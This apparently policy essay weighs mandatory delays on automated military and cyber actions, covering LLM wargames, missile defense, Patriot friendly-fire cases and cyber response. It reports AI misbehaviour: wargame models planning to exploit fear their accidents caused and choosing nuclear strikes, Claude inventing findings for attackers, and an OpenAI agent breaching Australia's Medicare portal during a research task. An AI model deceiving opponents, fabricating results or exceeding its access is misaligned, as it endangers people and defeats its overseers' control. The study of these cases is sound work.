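With a deadline, the median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game rose from 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which lies between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning. In one deadline game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes. A random accident in the simulation turned that choice into all-out nuclear war. Claude and Gemini were about as aggressive with a deadline as without one.

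The deadline in these games was a final turn that decided the winner. It didn't give the models less time to think, so the results can't show whether ten minutes produces a better decision than one. They suggest a different danger, that a losing side may take extreme risks when it believes it has no later chance to recover. Even that is uncertain, because the deadline games also had more alarming stories, including one in which the models were told that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, and twelve games are too few to do so.

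A poorly designed delay could create a last chance of this kind. If a commander's permission to strike lapses at midnight and renewing it would take days, the commander may strike at 11:55 on evidence that would have seemed too weak that morning.

The games also give some reason to doubt that longer reasoning would make a model more cautious. Before every choice, the models had to assess the situation and predict the opponent's next move, yet none ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Payne ran no games without those steps, so the models might have been even more aggressive without them.

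Most games included at least one accident, in which the simulation replaced a model's nuclear-level choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that made the choice knew it was an accident. That side could explain this in its public statements, which is what a pause between real enemies would ideally allow. But in several passages Payne quotes, the model planned to exploit the fear its accident had caused. Extra time to communicate would have helped the opponent only if the message was honest and the opponent believed it.

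*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested a wider range of models with much simpler questions. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country each model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8–22% depending on the model.

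Payne, by contrast, reports nuclear use in 95% of his games. Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of individual choices. An average game contained about 31 choices across both sides. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include at least one. Payne's figure also counts every action that scored 450 or more, which includes threats to destroy cities as well as actual strikes. The remaining difference may come from the back-and-forth of a crisis, which a single question can't reproduce, or from the models and stories used. Neither study included human players for comparison.

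The benchmark tested whether models answered differently when added sentences said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences raised the share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons by about four to eight percentage points for three models, with no significant change for the other five. This weakly supports Payne's finding that a more desperate situation can make some models more aggressive, but the benchmark didn't test deadlines.

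The benchmark's results on consistency are more useful for designing a delay. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Running a question five times takes little time, and a leader who saw a split result would have reason not to rely on the first answer. A unanimous result would be less informative, because repeated runs of one model can repeat the same mistake. Gemini gave the most consistent answers of the eight models, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

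### What trading halts can teach

In stock markets, automated systems have reacted to one another faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010, a large sale of futures contracts tied to US share prices set off a rapid fall that traders later called the flash crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes how high-frequency trading programs deepened the fall by rapidly passing the contracts back and forth. Market losses reached about $1 trillion.

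The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

A five-second pause could matter because the programs worked in fractions of a second. Each sale lowered the price, which led other programs to sell. The halt broke that cycle and gave buyers time to place orders at prices that now looked cheap. A single episode can't prove that the halt caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway, but the explanation fits the timing.

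Trading halts can also make a panic worse. Investors who expect trading to stop have a reason to sell before it does, and their sales may trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016 and suspended the rule within days, after it had stopped trading on two of its first four days. The episode is consistent with a rush to sell before the halt, though share prices were already under pressure and many investors might have sold without the rule.

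The military equivalent would be a commander who fires early because a pause is about to begin. The risk is greatest when everyone can see that the pause is close. For example, if a rule suspends attacks after the hundredth strike in a day, both sides know at the ninety-fifth that a pause is near. A delay that applies to every escalatory action from the start gives them less reason to hurry, because there is no cutoff to act before.

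The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's article proposes a wartime mechanism similar to the trading halt. States would agree on a measure of escalation, perhaps based on the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the kinds of weapons in use. If the measure rose too fast, autonomous weapons and AI advisory systems on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued. The article concedes that an aggressor might stay just below the trigger and that defenders might lose ground during a pause, but argues that preventing a wider war is worth those losses.

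A military pause differs from a market halt because no one can impose it on all sides. An exchange can stop every trader at once, so none gains by continuing while the others wait. A country that pauses alone is more like a trader who promises not to sell while everyone else carries on. A treaty might require all sides to pause, but, as discussed earlier, outsiders can't see whether a delay is in place.

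Exchanges have two further advantages. They can measure prices exactly, whereas enemies may disagree about how many strikes there have been or who carried them out. They can also cancel some trades made at obviously mistaken prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike that has killed people.

### What has to happen during the wait

These cases suggest breaking q into three probabilities: that useful evidence arrives before the wait ends, that the reviewer recognizes what it means, and that the reviewer then stops the action. If the alarm is false and these probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, each assuming the previous step succeeded, then q is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.28.

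To be useful, evidence that arrives during a pause should come from a source that doesn't share the first source's faults. A different kind of sensor may qualify, or a direct message from the opponent if there is some way to check it. A second display of the same data or a second run of the same AI model doesn't qualify. The length of the pause should also match when the evidence will arrive. If a second radar can't detect the missile until the fourth minute, a three-minute pause uses up time and ends just before the radar can help.

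The reviewer then needs enough time and training to interpret the evidence, and a real opportunity to say no. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of an American missile attack was false and reported it as a false alarm. Another officer may approve the strike out of the fear of blame described earlier, however long the pause lasts.

A longer delay mainly improves the chances that useful evidence arrives and that the crew understands it. If it raised the first of these from 0.8 to 0.95, q would rise only from 0.28 to 0.33. If better protection for officers who refuse raised the chance that the crew then stops the strike from 0.5 to 0.9, q would reach 0.50 with the same delay. The government with vulnerable nuclear forces in the earlier example should wait if the probability of a real attack is below 22%. Better protection for officers would raise that threshold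 to about 33%. These figures are invented, but a planner could estimate each chance separately in exercises by giving crews false alarms and recording whether they received the evidence, understood it and stopped the strike.

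## Delays in missile defense

Missile defense is the usual example of a decision that cannot be delayed, because a nuclear warhead that gets through may destroy a city. But the defender has plenty of time during one part of a long-range missile's flight and almost none during the others. Air defense crews have also killed people on their own side by firing too soon.

### How much time each phase gives

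During the boost phase, the hot exhaust makes a missile easy to see, and one hit can stop all its warheads before they separate. But according to the American Physical Society, an interceptor has to reach the missile within about two to four minutes of launch, so the defense must fire less than a minute after its sensors confirm the launch.

The midcourse phase is the 20 to 30 minutes the warhead spends in space. US interceptors in Alaska and California are built to hit warheads during this phase. The defender has time to think, but the warhead is harder to find because discarded rocket parts and any decoys travel alongside it. In a vacuum, even a light balloon keeps pace with a warhead.

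A delay in this phase can use up the time for a second shot. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, independent of the others. A defender with enough time fires one, watches, and fires another only if the first misses. That takes 1.5 interceptors per warhead on average and lets through one warhead in four. If a mandatory delay leaves time for only one round of firing, the defender has to launch two at each warhead to get the same protection, which takes a third more interceptors.

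The terminal phase, a warhead's final descent, is too short for a useful discussion. But sensors may already have been tracking the warhead for 20 minutes by then, so a commander can give permission to fire in advance. Shorter-range missiles, like those Iraq fired in 2003, land only a few minutes after launch.

### The price of thirty seconds

Golden Dome, the missile defense program that President Trump ordered in 2025, is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles during the boost phase. It would need a great many, because each one is out of range of any given launch site for most of its orbit.

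In the February 2025 revision of its report, the American Physical Society estimated how many interceptors would have to be in orbit to stop a North Korean attack. It compared a system that fires almost automatically with one that allows 30 seconds of "decision time" after the first estimate of the missile's path. Operators would use that time to check whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other rocket or a trick, and whether the defense is working properly.

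| Missiles launched almost together | Interceptors, no decision time | Interceptors, 30 seconds | Extra interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| 4 liquid-fuel | 1,600 | 2,200 | 600 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 | 1,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 | 2,000 |
| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 | 20,000 |

A 30-second delay matters so much against solid-fuel missiles because they burn out sooner. In these estimates, North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. Sensors take about 45 seconds to detect it and computers take another 20 to work out where to aim, so the first interceptor can launch after 65 seconds. The last useful hit comes 285 seconds after the missile's launch, which gives the interceptor 220 seconds to reach it, or 190 with the delay. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds. The first interceptor can launch after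 45 seconds and the last useful hit comes at 165, which leaves 120 seconds, or 90 with the delay.

A simplified calculation gives nearly the same results as the table. The interceptors accelerate for about 40 seconds, so they travel roughly as far as they would in 20 fewer seconds at full speed. Against the solid-fuel missile, the delay cuts the equivalent time at full speed from 100 seconds to 70. The area each interceptor can cover is proportional to the square of the distance it can travel, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of its original size, and the defender needs about twice as many interceptors. Against the liquid-fuel missile, the delay cuts the time from 200 seconds to 170, and the defender needs about 38% more interceptors.

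By the same calculation, a one-minute delay would raise the number of interceptors needed against a single solid-fuel missile from 1,600 to about 10,000. With a two-minute delay, no number would be enough, because the last useful moment to intercept the missile would pass before any interceptor had launched.

The society put the initial cost of 400 interceptors at $8–13 billion, or roughly $20–32 million each. At that price, 30 seconds of decision time against ten liquid-fuel missiles would cost $30–49 billion, or more than $1 billion a second. Against ten solid-fuel missiles, it would cost $400–650 billion. Cheaper rockets could cut these figures by a factor of ten or more if the military matched commercial prices, but it would also have to keep replacing old satellites.

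The interceptor counts are optimistic. They assume that every interceptor works and that the attacker does nothing to confuse the defense, and they leave Alaska and the northernmost parts of the rest of the country undefended.

Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, gives slightly higher numbers with 30 seconds of decision time, at 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 for ten. Frederick Lamb, a physicist who chaired the society's study, points out that Golden Dome is also meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles. A missile from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds. The defense probably couldn't fire before 45 seconds even if it were fully automatic, and it would usually need at least 30 more to establish that the rocket was an attacking intercontinental missile, so half the available time would be gone before the first shot. If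 Lamb is right, a program that saves money by leaving out the 30 seconds would often fire at something it had not yet identified.

For interceptors on ships or drones, a delay can make interception impossible, however much is spent. The American Physical Society found that a fast interceptor could reach a Hwasong-18 launched from north-central North Korea towards Los Angeles in time only from a very small area off the coast. Even that required firing with no delay and assumed that North Korea's defenses reached no more than 100 kilometers out to sea. Thirty seconds of decision time shortens the interceptor's reach by about 135 kilometers, which eliminates the area entirely. More interceptors wouldn't help unless China or Russia let the United States station them on its territory.

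The slower Hwasong-15 would allow some decision time if it were heading for Los Angeles, but almost none if heading for Boston. A rule can't easily depend on the target, because the defender generally doesn't know it in advance.

Better sensors and machine learning might speed up the aiming calculation, though the society says nobody has yet worked out by how much. If software saved ten seconds against a solid-fuel missile, a commander could use them to check the target. But by the calculation above, the same ten seconds could instead let the program buy about 17% fewer interceptors, which a government short of money may prefer.

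### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In the first case, a short wait would probably have saved the crew.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The battery signaled the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men on board the aircraft.

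The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry, says that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because its designers had based it on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to other units' information about aircraft in the area.

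The American investigation found that the crew had followed the rules, and it found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The rules were part of the failure because they let a crew fire in self-defense at something that might have had people aboard.

ARI, a US advocacy group, estimates that less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact in the Tornado case. A ten-second check would have been impossible in that time, but it would have taken only a small part of the minute that British investigators estimated. The British estimate deserves more weight because the investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries' personnel.

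After the Tornado's loss, the Army introduced a hold for approval. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how units switched their launchers to standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could still choose a target, but it couldn't fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot.

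The hold failed within days, on 2 April, when radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The switch that prepared the launcher also removed the last barrier to firing, which the officer either didn't know or forgot under pressure. A safer design would have required a separate command to fire.

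The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's account, which differs somewhat from Hawley's. Two Patriot batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command center then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley and Central Command disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. If Central Command is right, a rule requiring confirmation from a second battery wouldn't have saved White, because a second battery made the same mistake.

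Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board concluded that the evidence available after launch had been good enough to abort this one. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The option is still useful for anyone designing a delay, because a crew that can destroy its own interceptor in flight can fire at once and keep checking, though a false alarm would waste a missile. The crew must know who has the authority to abort and what evidence should prompt it.

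Patriot also did its main job in this war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. A long delay on every shot could have let some of those missiles through.

But those nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to produce a tragedy. By Hawley's count, two of the system's eleven missile engagements hit friendly planes. The board blamed the system's largely automatic operation, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, and recommended giving operators more control. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to counter the opening salvo of a nuclear war, when friendly aircraft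 would have been a minor concern.

It is easier to give operators more control over engagements with aircraft than with ballistic missiles. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for people to carry out directly. One compromise would be to require a check before firing at possible aircraft but let the system fire immediately at ballistic missiles. This might have saved the Tornado, if supposed anti-radiation missiles had counted as possible aircraft, but not the F/A-18, which the system had labeled a ballistic missile.

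A similar mistake came after those of 2003, on 22 December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in what Central Command called an apparent case of friendly fire (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aviators ejected safely.

### When an interception can widen a war

Interception does not normally escalate a conflict, but a mistaken shot can kill the opponent's citizens. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

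Orbital interceptors could also destroy a rocket that isn't part of an attack. Rockets carry satellites into space several times a week, and armed forces regularly test missiles. Some of these launches may look like an attack for the first minute or so. If an automatic American system destroyed a Chinese satellite launcher in peacetime, China's government would have to judge whether the United States had done it on purpose.

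The risk adds up even if the system is very accurate. Suppose it tracks 250 harmless launches a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. Over 15 years, the chance that it fires at a harmless rocket at least once is about 31%. Under the earlier waiting test, the possible harm from such a mistake justifies some delay even when time is short, unless there are other strong reasons to think an attack is under way.

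A government could keep the system disarmed outside a crisis, which would reduce the risk without delaying every shot. It could also prevent the system from firing at launches that other governments had announced, although an attacker might then announce a satellite launch and send a missile.

Even a correct boost-phase shot may affect countries outside the fight. The American Physical Society says the defense would have to intercept many North Korean missiles hundreds of kilometers inside China. It might fire dozens of interceptors, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia. A hit might stop the missile's engines without destroying its warhead, which could then fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada. The society notes that the explosion would happen during a nuclear war and probably over thinly populated land, but the government of the country it hit might not know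 whose warhead it was or where it was headed.

Interceptors in orbit could also destroy satellites, including those a rival uses to watch for missile launches. A rival that saw many interceptors fire at once might not know straight away whether they were heading for a missile or for its satellites. Anyone writing a rule that exempts interception from delay should therefore consider where the interceptor will fly and what else it might hit.

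### What US policy requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. The definition includes supervised systems, such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it sets no minimum time for making a decision. Its main check is that senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

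One exemption from this review is for local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, in which weapons arrive too quickly or in numbers too large for people to handle each one. It covers systems that protect staffed bases and crewed vehicles or ships. An operator must supervise the system, and it may select only objects, not people, as targets. A separate exemption covers the defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles.

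The directive imposes no delay. Its exemption lets a weapon skip the full review, but the weapon must still meet the directive's requirements for human judgment and testing. A Patriot battery guarding an air base fits the exemption fairly well. Golden Dome's interceptors would probably need the full review if they chose targets by themselves, because an orbital system that protects a whole continent is hard to describe as local defense. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

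The 2023 version appears to have remained in force at the end of 2026. ARI treated it as current policy in April, when it proposed its five-second minimum, with an exception for time-critical defenses. In July, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) for updating the department's definitions. At the time, people still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

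Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to deploy such weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo with plans for a new four-star command for drones and other uncrewed systems, due to reach its first stage of readiness by 1 October 2027. Vincent reports no change to the directive, but more autonomous weapons would mean more systems to review and more pressure to use the exemptions and waivers.

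### Who would decide in Golden Dome

Officials have said little in public about who would give the order to fire. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that slides the Defense Department showed to companies in August 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials didn't explain what it would mean in practice. The officials also wanted interceptors that could hit missiles at every stage of flight, including the short boost phase after liftoff.

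Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave the clearest description of the human role. He spoke of moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Software would recommend when to intercept, and two people might do work that now takes a dozen. Wald was describing his own vision at a separate conference, so his remarks aren't evidence of what the Pentagon has decided.

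In a March 2026 podcast, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a scenario in which a Chinese hypersonic missile left the United States 90 seconds to respond (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. Michael considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would take place in space, against something that was itself attacking. He said the military was working on procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

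Michael's argument is strongest once sensors have established that the object is a weapon heading for the United States. It is much weaker in the boost phase, when it may still be unclear whether the launch is an attack or is carrying a satellite. His second example, a laser that shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep, is closer to the local defense that Directive 3000.09 already exempts from review.

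The Pentagon has made a firmer promise about nuclear weapons. A senior defense official said a human would remain in the loop for every decision on whether to use them, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report reprinted by The Inquirer. That promise doesn't cover Golden Dome's interceptors, which are designed to destroy missiles without a nuclear explosion.

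### Permission during an attack or before it

The article in The Inquirer is mainly about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Michael asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the ban would stop the military from using Claude against missiles headed for the United States.

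People on the two sides gave incompatible accounts of Amodei's answer. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Michael asked about hypersonic missiles in early December 2025. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Inquirer dates the conversation to January and reports that it concerned an intercontinental missile. A defense official paraphrased Amodei as saying that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out.

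Anthropic called this account "patently false". A spokesman said that every version of the contract the company had proposed would have allowed Claude to support missile defense.

Michael's own account partly supports the company. He said in the podcast that Anthropic offered an exception when he raised the hypersonic missile and another when he raised a swarm of drones. This suggests that by the end of the talks the company was willing to give permission in advance, though it doesn't establish what Amodei first replied. Michael still objected, because he couldn't predict everything the military might need over the next 20 years. He wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused, saying that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply chain risk, cutting it off from defense work.

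Whatever Amodei said, a rule requiring such a call would be useless in Michael's 90-second case, because an officer would have to reach an authorized person at the company, explain the situation and wait for an answer. Getting permission in advance would avoid that delay during an attack.

Michael's objection to a list of exceptions is reasonable if each exception names a particular weapon or scenario, because an enemy may use something that isn't on the list. But permission for any lawful use would also cover attacks on people and territory, many of which leave enough time to ask first. A contract could instead permit a function, such as intercepting any incoming weapon, so that a new kind of missile wouldn't require another negotiation.

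Neither side explained what Claude would do in those 90 seconds. Patriot and similar systems already use specialized software to track targets and guide interceptors, and a general-purpose AI model may be too slow or too unreliable to replace it. If the military did give such a model a part in an interception, the model might still refuse a request that the contract allowed, or the network connecting it to the crew might fail. The military would have to test for both before an attack.

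## Delays in cyber defense

Whether a delay makes sense in cyber defense depends largely on whose computers the response affects. Network defenders often don't know who is attacking them, whereas a missile defense crew can usually see on radar where a missile came from. Some ways of stopping a cyberattack would also damage computers that belong to somebody else.

Containment affects only the defender's own network. Defenders can also act on a third party's systems, such as a company's server that the attacker has taken over without the owner's knowledge. Strike-back disrupts or damages the attacker's own systems. It is the most likely of the three to widen a conflict, though tampering with a third party's computers can also cause a dispute with the country where those computers are located.

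### How fast intrusions spread

Security companies measure "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move to another system after entering a network. CyberScoop reported that among the criminal intrusions the US security company CrowdStrike tracked in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. The record a year earlier was 51 seconds. Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* gives averages of 98 minutes for 2021 and 48 for 2024. The average fell by about 21% a year between 2021 and 2024, and by 40% in 2025.

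ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026), from another security company, puts the 2025 average at 34 minutes and the fastest case at about four minutes. Both companies sell protection against fast attacks and see mainly their own customers' networks, but their averages are close enough to make half an hour a reasonable planning figure. Some intruders do harm sooner, and one began copying data out of the network within four minutes of entry, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). Others stay hidden for long periods, and a defender who discovers one may have days to decide what to do.

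AI's share of the acceleration is harder to determine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but that figure measures how many attackers have adopted AI, not how much time it saved them. ReliaQuest also points to stolen logins with wide privileges, which let intruders skip slow steps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed software flaws within days and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time.

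AI also lets a small team attack many organizations at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that misused the company's model, Claude. Claude did 80–90% of the work against about 30 organizations, according to SecureWorld's news summary *Anthropic* (2025). The attackers got into only a few of them (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025). Claude also exaggerated some of its findings and invented others, so the attackers still had to check its work.

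If each isolation is held for approval, an attack on this scale could produce requests faster than a person can review them. Suppose one officer must approve every isolation and spends five minutes on each. If thirty alarms sound together, the officer will have dealt with only five by the time the average intruder breaks out, and the last network will wait two and a half hours for a decision.

### Containment and the cost of acting at once

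If software wrongly disconnects an office computer, somebody loses an hour's work, but if it waits and an intruder spreads, the organization may lose its whole network. On the scale used for the waiting rule, let H be 1, L be 50 and q be 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5 / 50.5, or about 0.01, so the software should disconnect the computer at once unless the chance of a real intrusion is below about 1%.

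Cutting off a hospital can do more harm, because patients may suffer. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and related services, according to Britain's National Audit Office. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 had no infection but still reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Some of those shutdowns may have prevented an infection, but they caused disruption even where there was nothing to contain. If the risk to patients raises H to 100, the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

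A defensive measure can also do great harm when there is no attack. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to help its software detect new threats. An error in the update crashed computers running Windows. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

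Before the outage, CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program but sent threat-detection updates to everyone at once, because those updates were supposed to keep pace with attackers. After the outage, it began releasing them in stages too, starting with a small group of machines, and gave customers more control over when they received them.

A staged release imposes a mandatory delay on most machines. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of them and waited an hour, the update would have crashed roughly 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. A crash is obvious within minutes, so q is high. But the other 99% go without the new protection for an hour, which matters if attackers are already using the method it detects.

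For containment, limiting how much one automatic action can affect is usually better than delaying every action. For example, software could isolate up to 20 ordinary computers immediately but need a person's consent to isolate more, or to act on any system that keeps patients alive or a headquarters in contact with its forces. The software could still respond immediately to an intruder who moves in 27 seconds, and a false alarm could not shut down the whole organization.

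Somebody also needs the authority to give that consent. In June 2026, a US presidential memorandum authorized the director of the National Security Agency to issue emergency directives for the government's most sensitive networks, according to *Trump Memo Expands NSA Role in Defending US Government Cyber Networks* (2026). Letting one official order many agencies to protect themselves removes one source of delay, but an order that reaches every agency at once could spread a mistake the way CrowdStrike's update did.

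### Computers that belong to somebody else

Attackers often work through hijacked computers, which may belong to a family, a university or a hospital. A defender who disables one may stop the attack but also harm an innocent owner. The owner or the hosting company can often disconnect the computer more safely because they know what else it does.

A required wait for approval suits some cyber defense operations, and US law enforcement already works under one. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malicious software from about 4,200 American computers after getting court warrants. The hackers had been using the software for years, so waiting for the warrants made little difference.

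Requiring approval protects bystanders only if the approver hears from someone who knows what the action will disrupt. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded a US court to give it control of internet addresses run by the company No-IP, because criminals were using some of them. The judge issued the order before No-IP could respond. Microsoft's filtering then failed, and No-IP estimated that millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. Calling No-IP beforehand might have exposed the problem.

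When harm is imminent, a defender can block traffic from a hijacked computer at the edge of its own network while looking for the computer's owner. This containment needs no one else's consent. The delay then applies only to entering or disabling the hijacked computer.

### How long it takes to identify an attacker

To strike back, a defender must know whose system it is hitting. To punish or deter a government, it must also know who ordered the attack. Analysts may trace an attack to a server within minutes but still need months to establish who controlled the server.

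| Intrusion | Who identified the source | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukraine's security service blamed Russia | 4 days |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | The US and British governments blamed Russia's military | 233 days |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | Unnamed US officials blamed Russia in the press | 15 days |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | The US and British governments formally blamed Russian military intelligence | 983 days |
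| AI-run espionage, September 2025 | Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group | About 2 months after detection |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI told Australia that its own agent was responsible | 84 days |

Public announcements overstate how long governments need to identify an attacker, because officials may wait for diplomatic or legal reasons after they have decided who was responsible. The CIA had reportedly reached high confidence about who was behind NotPetya by November 2017, three months before the White House made its public statement. But even the four days Ukraine took are about 200 times the average breakout time CrowdStrike reported, and Ukraine had an obvious suspect because it was already fighting Russian-backed forces.

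NotPetya also shows how far an attack can travel from its apparent target. It entered through Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Because the program demanded a ransom, it first looked like the work of criminals, but victims who paid could not recover their files.

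The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea began during the opening ceremony on 9 February and took down the official website and the stadium's wireless network. The attackers had planted clues that pointed to North Korea, and researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed the following month that the most persuasive one was forged. An automatic system that matched the code against known attackers might have attributed the attack to North Korea within minutes, while Kim Jong Un's sister was in the stadium as a guest. Asking more analysts would have helped little if they had all relied on the forged clue. Organizers restored their systems in about 12 hours without retaliating.

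An agent built by OpenAI got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026 while working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). It was working for neither a state nor a criminal group. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

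Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which compiles reports by the Guardian and other outlets, gives a timeline of the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it in mid-August while reviewing its agents' earlier activity. It emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. Staff read the email the next day, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious about the wait.

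An automatic strike-back in June could have hit computers used by an American company, in a country allied with Australia, because of a research task that had gone wrong. Calling OpenAI would have been better, but the Australian government would first have had to notice the intrusion and trace it. A shorter review period before strike-back would not have shortened the 12 days between OpenAI's email and the agency's first questions.

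### Who may authorize a US strike-back

US law lets the armed forces strike back in cyberspace but generally requires a senior official to authorize it. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* allows the defense secretary to conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized", including in response to attacks by foreign powers. Under a 2018 law, if the president and defense secretary find that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks, they may let Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, disrupt it abroad. A December 2022 law lets the president authorize a similar response to any foreign power's campaign against the government or critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

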